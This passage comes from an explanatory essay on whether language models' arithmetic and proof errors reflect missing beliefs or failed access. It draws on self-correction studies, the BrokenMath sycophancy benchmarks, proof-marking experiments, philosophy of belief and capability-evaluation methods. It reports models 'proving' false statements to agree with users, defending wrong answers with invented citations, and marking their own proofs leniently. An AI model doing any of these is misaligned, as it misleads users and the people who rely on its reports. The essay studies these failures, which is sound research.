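A second task in the same study is better evidence, because a habit of saying "No" can't explain both of GPT-4's answers. The model read a list of flights and had to say whether any series of them led from one city to another. None did, but it said "Yes" 442 times out of 500 and described a route that contained an impossible step. When the researchers asked about those steps separately, it rejected them in 417 of the 442 cases.

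Writing out its working lets a model avoid committing to an answer in the first word, but this doesn't always help. When each question covered three numbers or three pairs of cities, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still got more than half wrong with step-by-step prompts. Newer models have also defended wrong answers with false claims. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph theory question to which Gemini 3 Flash usually gave the wrong answer. In over half of its responses, the model falsely claimed that a mathematician named Speckenmeyer had proved that answer in 1988. It's unclear whether the model would have rejected this claim if asked about it separately.

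### Checking takes less work than finding

Showing by trial division that 9677 is prime requires trying all 25 primes up to 97, while showing that 13 is not a factor takes one division. A model may be able to do one division in a forward pass but not 25, so it can fail the first task and pass the second without any change in what it knows about primes. Similarly, in proofs, one counterexample is enough to refute a false lemma, but finding the correct lemma may take a long search.

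GPT-4 could reject 13 × 745 and still not recognise 9677 as prime, because the number might have had some other factor, so it makes sense to diagnose the two errors separately. "Not prime" looks like a performance failure, in which the model had too little computation before its first word. The false factor is a better candidate for an access failure, because the model could test that claim but either didn't or did so without any effect on what it wrote.

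Even for the false factor, the later check doesn't show that the model had the right answer when it made the mistake. The second question supplies the number 13 and starts a new computation, which may be the first time the model works out the remainder. To find out whether it had the remainder earlier, researchers would have to examine its activations when it wrote the false factor.

### Errors in the model's own text

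Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested recognition without changing the question. He planted the same mistake either in the user's message or at the end of the model's own answer, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. He defines the *blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy after the model's own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own text instead of a user's. For example, a model that recovers from 60% of errors in a user's text and 15% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. The gap appeared even on trivial questions. One model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same sentence was in its own answer, it stopped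 without correcting it.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy after errors planted in its own output rose from 57% to 90%, about the same as that of DeepSeek-R1, the matching reasoning model. "Wait" contains no mathematics, so the models must have been able to work out the correction. But the word also makes a model keep writing when it would otherwise have stopped, and it hints that something is wrong. That hint could also lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

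Training data seems to be a large part of the cause of the blind spot. Tsui found that ordinary training examples contain almost no corrections, while those for reasoning models contain many, and that reasoning models had little or no blind spot. When he trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, its blind spot on the test problems shrank by 76%. Over 98% of those examples were not about mathematics, so the training is unlikely to have taught the model much arithmetic.

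These figures are for planted errors, which the model might never have made itself. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the share of mistakes they had the knowledge to catch. The other 90% or so may reflect ignorance, or a check that went wrong in the same way as the original answer. We can therefore infer little from the 64.5% about how many everyday mistakes are access failures.

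*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports a similar effect. When researchers relabelled a model's wrong thought as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory, the model often corrected it explicitly, which it rarely did when the thought was labelled as its own. Models adopted wrong claims from outside at most 3.3% of the time, but a single instruction to trust the claim removed this resistance.

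### Proving false theorems

Asking a model to prove a statement implies that the statement is true, even if the user doesn't say so. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) took 501 problems from competitions held in 2025, had a model turn each one into a plausible false statement, and had an olympiad medallist check them. They asked eleven models to prove the false statements. GPT-5 accepted 28.5% of them and DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 70.1%. This is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

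Some of these failures probably reflect ignorance. On problems that called for a proof, GPT-5 "proved" 20.8% of the false statements when it had solved the true version and 47.2% when it hadn't. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. Failures on problems the model had solved are the better candidates for access failures, because its solution in another run suggests it could do the relevant mathematics, although a small model judged which proofs counted as solutions.

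Petrov and colleagues argue that the models don't sincerely believe the false statements. Their evidence is that Qwen3-4B, which went along with 55.5% of the false statements, tried to prove the opposite in 97.7% of cases when asked to. This shows that the model argues for whichever side it is told to prove. But a model with no information about which side was right would do the same, so the test can't show that Qwen3-4B had recognised the statements as false.

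A neutral question is more informative. Dekoninck and colleagues built a successor, BrokenArXiv, from recent research papers. For the 56 problems of March 2026, they also showed three models the true and false versions and asked whether each was true:

| Model | Score when asked to prove the false version | False versions called false | True versions called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 60.7% | 18.7% |
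| GLM 5.1 | 12.1% | 49.1% | 36.6% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 7.1% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

Replies that openly rejected the statement or admitted failure earned full marks in the first column, so Gemini can have given them in at most about 14% of its attempts. Yet it called 61% of the same statements false when the question was neutral, and it seldom called true ones false. It could evidently have recognised that many of the statements it claimed to prove were false. GLM 5.1 could barely tell the true and false versions apart, and Step 3.5 Flash couldn't at all. Agreeing with the user is only part of the problem for those two models, since they didn't do well on the neutral question either.

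Asking a model to check the statement first also helps. In *BrokenMath*, this lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.4 percentage points, more than any other model's. By contrast, in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), a user's wrong answer reduced models' accuracy by 11%, or by 34% when it came with a plausible model-written justification.

The best models have improved a lot. GPT-6 Astra claimed no false proofs in 168 attempts on the August 2026 problems. Dekoninck and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 53 false statements and their true counterparts from September, with two attempts at each. It claimed a proof in 2 of the 106 attempts on false statements and 70 of the 106 on true ones. General caution would have made it hold back equally on both, so it must have had some information about which statements were true. Other current models are much worse. Gemini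 4 Argon scored 39.8% on the October problems, where always giving up would have scored 66.7%.

### Models as markers of proofs

A false theorem has one decisive flaw, while a proof of a true theorem can be wrong in many ways. Dekoninck and colleagues had three models mark one another's proofs, and their own, for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad:

| Author of the proofs | Human mark | Marked by GPT-5.4 | Marked by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Marked by Claude Opus 4.6 |
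|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 53 points when humans marked its proofs, and deducted 41 when it marked them itself. If it deducted those points for the right reasons, it recognised more than three quarters of what was wrong. But it marked with a detailed guide drawn from correct solutions, which it didn't have when it wrote the proofs, so it may have found the faults by comparing the proofs with the guide. There were also only six problems, and the human reviewers could read the models' comments.

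Gemini and Opus both marked their own proofs too generously, but Gemini was more generous to Opus's proofs than to its own, so a preference for one's own work is not the main explanation. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for university-level proofs. After it adjusted for proof quality and marker strictness, models showed almost no preference for proofs from their own model family, and general leniency was a much larger problem.

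Language models mark proofs better when they have a reference solution. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), o3 gave weak proofs 1.7 more points out of seven without a reference solution or marking scheme than with both. Of the 20 largest disagreements, 80% involved proofs that looked sophisticated but contained basic logical errors. *RefGrader* (2025) also found that reference solutions improve marking, and notes that deciding whether a proof is correct is easier than giving it an exact mark.

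Average marks can hide these mistakes. An automatic marker in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gave 14 models average marks that correlated with human marks at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, but its developers still recommend that people check individual results. Models also have trouble choosing among their own answers. When Petrov and colleagues had Qwen3-235B pick the best of its four responses to each false theorem, its sycophancy rate fell by only 8.4 points, although the four included a truthful response much more often than that. The model often preferred a false proof to a truthful response it had also produced.

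### Asking the same question many times

A model can be asked the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If its wrong answers vary, it is probably making different slips in different runs, but if it gives the same wrong answer every time, a wrong rule or a false belief is more likely. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that the model gives when it picks the most probable words and repeats in all 15 random samples.

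A model that gets a question right with probability q on each attempt will be wrong k times in a row with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. For 15 attempts, this is 3.5% if q is 0.2, but 46% if q is 0.05. Fifteen failures in a row are therefore good evidence that the model rarely finds the answer, but weak evidence that it never does.

GPT-6.1 Sol is a good example of a model with a false belief. In the September test, it got the truth value wrong in four attempts, all on the same question. It claimed to prove the false version both times and rejected the true version both times, always citing a 1996 theorem to which a 2026 paper had just found a counterexample. The model's reasoning may have been sound, and a mathematician who trusted the literature would have made the same mistake.

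Models can also give the same wrong answer because they stop searching too early. Gemini 3 Flash's graph theory question asks what share of the points in a network one may have to delete to remove every loop, if each point has at most four one-way connections. The answer is 3/7, but 89.6% of attempts by a range of models gave 2/5. The models agreed because they found the same easy example, five points all connected to one another, which gives 2/5. To reach 3/7, one has to find a particular network of seven points. Some models defended 2/5 with invented citations and others with faulty proofs.

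A fixed defect in a computation, such as one of Qwen3-4B's faulty carry estimates, also repeats, because the randomness in sampling affects only which token the model picks, and the activations for a given text stay the same. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a model marked one proof 16 times and gave it 7 out of 7 each time, so taking a vote couldn't have brought the mark closer to the human mark of 5. One of the 16 responses mentioned the error, but only as "a minor typographical error".

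Changing the problem slightly is a better way to tell a fixed defect from a wrong rule. A faulty carry estimate should cause errors only in borderline sums, while a wrong rule, such as the carry flag, should fail on every sum where it differs from addition.

Wrong answers that vary between runs can also mislead. A model that is only guessing at a cosine may give a different decimal each time, but so can a model with a sound method if the calculation is so long that nearly every run contains a slip. Their final answers would look much alike, and only the written steps would reveal the difference.

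Asking a model how confident it is, which could in principle replace many of these samples, did not work well in *BrokenMath*. Petrov and colleagues took 16 responses to each false theorem from two Qwen models and selected the one with the highest or the lowest stated confidence. The best result, a 6.4-point drop in Qwen3-235B's sycophancy rate, came from choosing its least confident response.

More recent models express doubt more usefully. GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong final answers to the research questions of August 2026 and presented all of them as guesses. Of the 72 proofs GPT-6.1 Sol claimed in the September comparison, 70 were for true statements. A model that labels its wrong answer a guess has some information about its own reliability, but it may have had none about the right answer.

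## Which of these failures are missing beliefs

GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is 13 × 745 and later denied that 13 is a factor. When it made the mistake, it may have lacked the belief that 13 is not a factor, or it may have had that belief and written something else. To decide which, we need an account of what a belief is as well as facts about the model. Philosophers have proposed several accounts, and one of the most influential implies that everyone has always believed every truth of arithmetic.

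### Belief as a set of possible worlds

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker describes beliefs in terms of *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have been. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. A person's belief state, B, is the set of worlds that are compatible with everything the person believes. The person believes a proposition P if P is true in every world in B, which means B is a subset of P. If someone isn't sure whether the capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty or Astana, their belief state includes some worlds where it is Almaty and some where it is Astana. Learning that it is Astana removes the worlds where it is Almaty.

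The account has the strange result that everyone believes every mathematical truth. The sum of 4718263 and 2541605 is 7259868 in every possible world, so the proposition that it is 7259868 is the set of all worlds. Every belief state is a subset of that set, so everyone believes the proposition. Every other mathematical truth is also true in all worlds, which makes it the same proposition. On this account, a wrong sum therefore can't show that a person or a model lacks a true belief about numbers.

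A person also believes every consequence of their beliefs, because if the premises are true throughout B and the conclusion is true wherever the premises are, then the conclusion is true throughout B. These two results are the core of the *problem of logical omniscience*. Parikh (2007) notes one absurd consequence in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, which is that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows all its theorems.

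Real people are not like this. Parikh cites a well-known question in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Half of a group of Princeton students said the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Parikh calls a belief state *incomplete* if the person accepts some premises but not a conclusion that follows from them, and *incoherent* if the person denies the conclusion. A model that accepts the rules of addition but keeps answering 7269868 would be incoherent.

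Stalnaker uses such coarse propositions because of how he understands belief. According to Soysal's *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, he thinks of a belief as a state that would carry information about the world under normal conditions, and that disposes a person to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the belief were true. Beliefs in this sense help people prepare for some possibilities and ignore others. The sum is the same in every possibility, so a belief about it would not help anyone do this.

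### Beliefs about sentences, and divided beliefs

Stalnaker's main reply is that apparent ignorance of mathematics is ignorance about sentences. In Soysal's example, Ola doesn't know that 5,801 is prime. On this view, she lacks the information that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses the one necessary truth. People could have used those words and digits differently, so the sentence expresses a truth in some worlds and not in others. Ola can be unsure which kind of world she is in. Similarly, a model that gives a wrong sum would lack information about which string of digits stands for the total.

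Mathematical ignorance doesn't feel like ignorance of language. Ola, for example, knows what "prime" means. Soysal thinks critics exaggerate the importance of this. If mathematicians investigate which sentences follow from their axioms, then mathematics is partly about sentences, and someone can understand the axioms without knowing everything that follows from them.

The main objection is that the reply still makes people know too much. Take the sentence "197 × 49 = 9,653", and suppose that Ola has never worked it out:

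1. Ola knows that each axiom of arithmetic expresses a necessary truth.
2. She knows that if the axioms do, so does every sentence that the rules of inference can derive from them.
3. The rules can derive "197 × 49 = 9,653". That is itself a necessary truth, so on Stalnaker's account she knows it.
4. It follows that the sentence expresses a necessary truth, and she knows whatever follows from what she knows.

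So Ola knows the answer after all. Stalnaker raised this problem himself and responded that a mind can be divided. A person may have several belief states, each guiding different tasks, and may never have combined their contents, which is what deduction does.

Soysal agrees that minds are sometimes divided but doubts that this explains every case. Ola could have all the axioms in mind at once, for a single task, and still not see that a theorem follows. Soysal therefore proposes that believing a mathematical truth also requires the computational ability to access the information about the sentence. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* likewise distinguishes divided belief from explanations based on how a thinker processes representations.

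Soysal's proposal suits language models better than Stalnaker's does. The first network that Bai and colleagues trained was given both factors and had only one task, and it failed because it had no way to compute the middle digits of the product. It would be odd to say that one part of the network believed the answer and another part didn't.

Parikh objects in general, though, to explaining ignorance by the difficulty of a computation. Difficulty in the technical sense is a property of infinite families of questions. Any single question is easy for a system that already has the answer, and if Goldbach's conjecture is true, a sound formal system could even have it as an axiom. The objection seems right as far as it goes. A sum is too hard only for a particular method with particular limits, so explaining a model's error this way requires knowing something about the model's method.

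### Information for a task

In *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), the philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop the idea of a divided mind in more detail. They describe a man called Jack who can't think of the name of the person in apartment 23-H when asked for it. But if someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she's the person in 23-H. A list of Jack's beliefs can't capture this, because he should be able to answer both questions if the list includes the fact about Beatrice, and neither if it doesn't.

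They replace the list with an *access table*. Each row pairs a situation, such as being asked a question, with the information immediately available to the person in that situation. Jack's table has the fact about Beatrice in the row for questions about her, but nothing useful in the row for questions about the apartment.

The table also explains how someone can accept every small step of an argument without seeing where it leads. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo consider a person whose confidence in each statement is a single number. If A obviously entails B, the person should be at least as confident in B as in A. Someone who follows this rule at every step from A to Z must be at least as confident in Z as in A, however long the chain, so a single number per statement can't describe a person who accepts each step but misses the conclusion. An access table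 can, because different rows can contain different steps, and the person has to think to bring them together. Long addition is a chain like this, since each column is easy to add but the total is hard to work out.

Elga and Rayo suggest attributing a belief to someone when the table as a whole predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with having it. They reject the view that someone believes whatever appears in at least one row, because a person can have contradictory information in different rows. Their suggestion leaves borderline cases, which seems right for Jack.

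They also use it to answer the worry that Stalnaker's approach is only about language. The logician Gottlob Frege believed that every concept has an extension, the set of things it applies to, until Bertrand Russell showed him that his system implied a contradiction. Frege's false belief was about sets, although he expressed it mostly by writing and accepting sentences. Similarly, someone who believes there's beer in the fridge is also disposed to say so, but the belief is still about beer. If that is right, a model's wrong sum could reflect a false belief about numbers even though the model only writes digits.

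If every prompt had its own row, the table would only record what a model did, without explaining any of it. Broader rows, such as "sums in the original format" and "sums with extra zeros", are more useful because each covers many cases.

### Sums that nobody has considered

In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*, a 1994 paper, Robert Audi distinguishes beliefs that people hold without thinking about them from a mere readiness to form a belief. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is in France, because they learned it and have kept it in memory. Most readers, however, have never thought about what 4,312 + 2,431 is. They don't yet believe that it's 6,743, but are able and inclined to form that belief once they do the addition.

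Elga and Rayo are less interested in whether a person has stored information or produces it when needed. They borrow a comparison between two booksellers, one who keeps a book in stock and one who prints it when a customer orders it. If the book arrives just as quickly either way, many customers won't care which bookseller they used. Similarly, information can be accessible in Elga and Rayo's sense even if the person has never stored it.

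They do argue against treating all beliefs as appearing only when someone asks. If Jack had no belief about Beatrice before the question, something in his mind must still explain why he answered so easily, and that looks like a memory. This is a good argument about Jack but a weaker one about sums, because the ability to add explains a quick answer to 4,312 + 2,431 and would explain thousands of other answers equally well.

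Having an answer stored is harder to distinguish from being able to produce it in a language model, because even naming a capital city takes computation through many layers. One possible test is how specific the stored information is. Researchers can edit a model to change a single fact, such as a capital, while leaving most others alone. If a model adds by a general method, there should be no separate place where the answer 6,743 is stored, and damage that removed this answer would also spoil many other sums.

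If Audi is right, the same error often reflects both ignorance and failed computation. Before a model works out a new sum, it doesn't believe the correct answer, and a failed computation keeps it from forming that belief.

### Whether models have beliefs at all

Some researchers think language models have no beliefs at all, because they only predict text. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call this inference a fallacy, because it confuses what training rewarded with everything the trained system does. Evolution selected human ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people also form true beliefs. A milder form of this skepticism, *fictionalism*, treats talk of a model's beliefs as a useful pretence.

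Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that an internal state is a belief only if being false counts as a defect in it. Carrying information is not enough, since tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife but the snow has no beliefs. Initial training rewards a model for matching text whether or not it is true, so the model's states may represent the world without being beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this, as can training on text that people selected for being true.

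For models that do have beliefs, they propose measuring strength of belief from the model's output probabilities. Ask whether p is the case, add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, and do the same for no. The strength of belief in p is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

where as(p) is the total probability of assenting and ds(p) the total probability of dissenting. If a model would say yes 45% of the time, no 15% of the time and avoid the question otherwise, cr(p) is 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues call this *revealed* belief and say that it won't work for a model that has learned to lie. Critics whom Millière and Buckner discuss also doubt that the probability of a word such as "yes" can measure confidence in a claim about the world.

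Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model instead. They want a representation by which the model marks statements as true or false, and they set four requirements:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It gives consistent results for related statements, and the same result when someone rephrases a statement without changing its meaning.
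- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it in deciding what to write.

Each comes in degrees. Accuracy alone isn't enough. The two philosophers had tested probes that classified simple statements as true or false. On a set of common facts, adding negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France" cut the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that merely correlated with truth in the original statements.

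*Interpretationists* attribute whatever beliefs best explain a system's behaviour, as people do with one another, and don't require any particular internal representation. *Deflating Deflationism* defends a cautious version of this view. It argues that everyday practice gives some justification for attributing beliefs to models, because belief, unlike consciousness, is a fairly undemanding notion. It compares a model that fails when a task is changed slightly with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor might well conclude that the student had memorised the answers.

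Some definitions of belief are too strict to be of much use here. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) formalises one on which a model believes a statement only if it also believes everything that follows logically from it. Logical truths follow from every statement, so a model would have to be logically omniscient to believe that Berlin is in Germany. Another of the paper's definitions, based on successful prediction, requires only relevant consequences and allows some failures.

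### Four errors compared

Four errors from the experiments on arithmetic separate these accounts. In each, the question is whether the model lacked a particular true belief:

- **The wrong carry.** Gemma 2 2B wrote a wrong hundreds digit while a probe could usually read the right one. The belief is that the sum has its correct value.
- **The middle digits.** Bai and colleagues' first network never learned to compute the middle of a four-digit product. The belief is that the product has its correct value.
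- **The padded sum.** Shintani's small network could add most two-digit numbers but failed when they had an extra zero in front. The belief is, for example, that 49 + 7 is 56.
- **The false factor.** GPT-4 gave 13 as a factor of 9677 and rejected it when asked separately. The belief is that 13 is not a factor.

| Account | Wrong carry | Middle digits | Padded sum | False factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
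| Stalnaker, on beliefs about numbers | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Elga and Rayo | Missing, as far as anyone has tested | Missing | Available in one format | Available for one question |
| Audi | Unclear | Missing | Unclear | Probably missing until asked |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Not established | Missing | Doubtful | Unknown |
| Hofweber and colleagues | Unknown | Can't be measured | Can't be measured | Present when asked |
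| Interpretationism | Probably missing | Missing | Doubtful | Probably present |
| No beliefs in models | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The accounts agree most about the middle digits. Every account that applies counts the belief as missing, except Stalnaker's, which rules out such gaps in advance. The network gave wrong products even on its training examples, and nobody found another question or format that brought out the right ones. Hofweber and colleagues' measure doesn't apply because the network only wrote digits and couldn't answer yes or no. The network might otherwise have counted as having beliefs, since its makers deliberately trained it on correct products.

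The wrong carry is harder to classify. A decodable digit meets something like the accuracy requirement, but tracks in the snow would meet it too. Nobody has shown that Gemma 2 2B uses the digit, and Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements concern whether a model marks whole statements as true, which takes more than having a digit somewhere in its activations. The probe's success doesn't fill a row in an access table either, because the probe makes the information available to the researchers, not to the model.

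The model could also have represented the sum wrongly, rather than not at all. Millière and Buckner describe a test for this kind of error in grammar. If a model uses a plural verb with a singular subject, researchers can check whether its activations represent the subject as plural, then change only that representation and see whether the verb becomes singular. If an incorrect representation of a carry turned out to cause the wrong digit in the same way, that would support saying the model had a false belief about the carry, provided the other requirements for belief were also met.

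How to interpret the network's failure on the padded sum depends largely on whether 49 + 7 and 049 + 007 are the same question. They are the same for anyone who understands the notation, so the network fails a basic test of coherence. Like the student in *Deflating Deflationism*, it did well only on familiar tests, although it was too small to have memorised them all. Stalnaker treats mathematical ignorance as ignorance about sentences. On his account, the two sums are different strings of digits, and the network could have information about one but not the other. His account is most convincing in this case.

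Elga and Rayo's view differs most clearly from Audi's in the case of the false factor. GPT-4 could quickly reject 13 when asked about it, so on Elga and Rayo's view the information was available for that task. But the model may never have tested 13 when it wrote the false factorisation, in which case, on Audi's view, it had at most a readiness to form the right belief. Schwarz, another philosopher who works on logical omniscience, makes a similar point about overlooking an easy checkmate in chess. He doubts that he believed in some impossible situation where his move was safe, and calls his problem one of access.

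By Hofweber and colleagues' measure, a model that always said no would have the right belief about every false factor, so a fair test would also include real factors. GPT-4 began its answer with "No" when asked whether 9677 is prime, so the same measure would presumably give it a very weak belief in the true answer, that it is prime.

If models have no beliefs, then the belief is trivially missing in all four cases, just as a calculator doesn't believe the right answer whether it works or not. Even then, it matters that one network lacked a method while GPT-4 could do a division it hadn't used, and we can describe both without mentioning belief.

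### Knowing how to multiply

Knowing how to multiply is different from believing that 127 × 82 is 10,414. Philosophers call the first *knowledge-how* and the second *knowledge-that*, a distinction associated with Gilbert Ryle's work in the 1940s. They disagree about whether knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge-that. Some say that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a certain way of riding is a way to ride one, while thinking of that way in practical terms.

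Elga and Rayo suggest that the difference may lie in what the information is available for. Competent cyclists usually begin a right turn by steering left, but most would say the opposite if asked how to turn. They have the information for riding but not for explaining. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method and described another. The reverse also happens when models state a method correctly but can't carry it out.

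Someone who can't multiply can still believe the right answer to a multiplication problem, for example after reading 10,414 off a calculator. Similarly, a model that can't multiply could have memorised the product, or the prompt could contain it. Knowing how to multiply doesn't guarantee having the belief either, since a person who multiplies well has no opinion about most products until they work them out.

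On Soysal's view, part of believing a mathematical truth is having some computational ability. Remembering an answer would presumably count as such an ability, so even on this view, a model could believe that 12 × 12 = 144 without being able to multiply.

In practice, lacking a procedure for multiplying two numbers is still strong evidence that a model has no belief about their exact product, if the numbers are too long for it to have memorised the answer and it has no calculator. It is weaker evidence that the model has no beliefs about the product's last digits or approximate size, which it can get right without having the exact answer.

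A performance failure can also leave a model without the right belief. If GPT-5 did its long multiplications without a calculator, it knew how to find most of the products it got wrong at its lowest reasoning setting. But it probably didn't believe the right answers when it gave the wrong ones, because it hadn't done enough of the multiplication to find them.

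## What capability and honesty evaluations may conclude

*Capability evaluations* test what a model can do, and *honesty evaluations* test whether it says what it believes. In both, a wrong answer is weak evidence when the correct answer is necessarily true, as in a multiplication problem. GPT-5 got about one in seven long multiplications right at its lowest reasoning setting and nearly all of them right at its highest, so the first result alone doesn't show that it can't multiply large numbers. If it gave two different products for the same problem, that wouldn't show that it was lying about one of them.

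### Succeeding when trying

An old idea in philosophy is that a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to language models. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. These conditions include the prompt, how the text is split into tokens and how each token is picked from the model's scores.

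The word "reliably" excludes answers that are correct by luck. A program that picked every token at random would occasionally write the right sum, but that wouldn't show that it can add.

Harding and Sharadin suggest a test for whether a model is trying to add that uses only its answers. An output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. "Trying" in this sense doesn't require a will. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer for 24 + 34, but the same one for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, it still gets 23 + 34 right, but it also answers 57 to 24 + 34, which shows that it was repeating a number rather than adding.

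To evaluate a model this way, an evaluator would ask it many questions under several sets of conditions and discard outputs that aren't attempts to answer, such as refusals and changes of subject. The evaluator would then check whether the remaining answers are reliably right under at least one set of conditions.

Slips are a problem for this test. Suppose a model adds two numbers correctly when the question uses the word "plus" but drops a carry when it uses the symbol. Because the answer changed with wording that doesn't affect the sum, a strict reading would discard both answers as non-attempts. The score would then leave out many slips, and an unreliable model could look reliable on the remaining questions. Shintani's small network, which failed when its numbers had an extra zero in front, would hardly ever count as trying to add.

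Harding and Sharadin anticipate some of this. They would vary the input only in ways the model will meet in use, they trust the result less when few outputs count as attempts, and they accept that evaluators may have to look inside the model. It also seems sensible to test whether a model's answers generally follow the correct sums, without requiring identical digits after every rewording.

### What a failed question supports

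On this account, a model has an ability if it succeeds under at least one set of conditions, so failure under one set can't rule the ability out. Such a failure can still support a narrower conclusion. If a model has to answer immediately and gets none of 20 randomly chosen seven-digit sums right, we can be 95% confident that its success rate on such sums, in that format and without written working, is below 14%.

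"This model cannot add seven-digit numbers" is a much broader claim, because it covers every reasonable way of asking. To support it, an evaluator would at least have to let the model write out its working, try other number formats, supply solved examples and the column method, ask repeatedly, and give the model some further training. Even then, an untried method might work. The claim is more reasonable if the errors fit a particular missing rule, as they did when Shintani's network used the hundreds digit as a carry flag. It is best supported when experiments on the model's internals show that the answer doesn't depend on digits it should depend on, as Bai and colleagues found in the network that never learned to multiply.

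Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which a smaller change was enough. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses. A later researcher noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

One experimental model can repeat some of its layers before answering. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars: the writer "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repeats it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. The prompt and the model's parameters were the same throughout, so the claim that the model gets this sentence wrong was true only of the runs with fewer repeats.

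Sometimes a narrow claim about one setting is the useful one. If a company wants a model to add up invoices without written working, failure in that setting is what matters, and doing better elsewhere doesn't help. Harding and Sharadin allow for abilities that are specific to a setting, and even a memorised list of answers can be enough for such an ability if no other questions come up. For a dangerous ability, performance under the best conditions is what matters, because someone who wants to misuse the model can look for those conditions.

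Comparisons between models have a similar problem, because the same prompt may suit one model better than another. GPT-5 adds more accurately when the length of the numbers is a multiple of three, so an addition test using only seven-digit numbers would probably understate its ability compared with a model that reads one digit at a time. Harding and Sharadin would compare each model under its own best conditions, as long as it is still attempting the task and not, say, copying an answer from the prompt.

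### Reporting the test conditions

Readers can judge a claim about ability only if they know how the researchers tested the model, but papers often leave this out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. The paper estimates that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

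They argue that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about a test set-up unless it includes an account of how the researchers elicited that ability. This seems right for arithmetic, where results depend heavily on the reasoning setting. They did not rerun any of the tests, so their audit can't show how many of the published conclusions are wrong.

Small handicaps can also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine features of a test each cut a model's score to 95% of what it would have been, the model keeps 63% of its full score. At 90% each, it keeps 39%. They acknowledge that treating the nine as independent is a simplification, because a good choice on one can partly make up for a bad choice on another.

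*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, requires developers to describe briefly how they prompted the model and sampled its answers. It requires this because the same model can perform very differently under different elicitation methods, and only the best available methods show the upper end of its ability. It cites evidence that a single technique, such as written working or training in tool use, can raise a model's score enough to rival that of a significantly larger model. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for ordinary academic evaluations.

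For arithmetic, the report should also cover the limit on answer length, any access to a calculator, and the marking rule. Without the marking rule, a reader would not know that some of the errors Sinha and colleagues recorded were correct sums in a forbidden format.

Even when researchers disclose which methods they tried, readers cannot tell whether those methods were enough. An evaluator could stop once new methods no longer raise the score, but this is only a rule of thumb. Filler tokens did not raise the accuracy of the models of 2023 but did raise that of some later ones, so a list of methods that was adequate for one generation may not be for the next.

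### Old abilities and new ones

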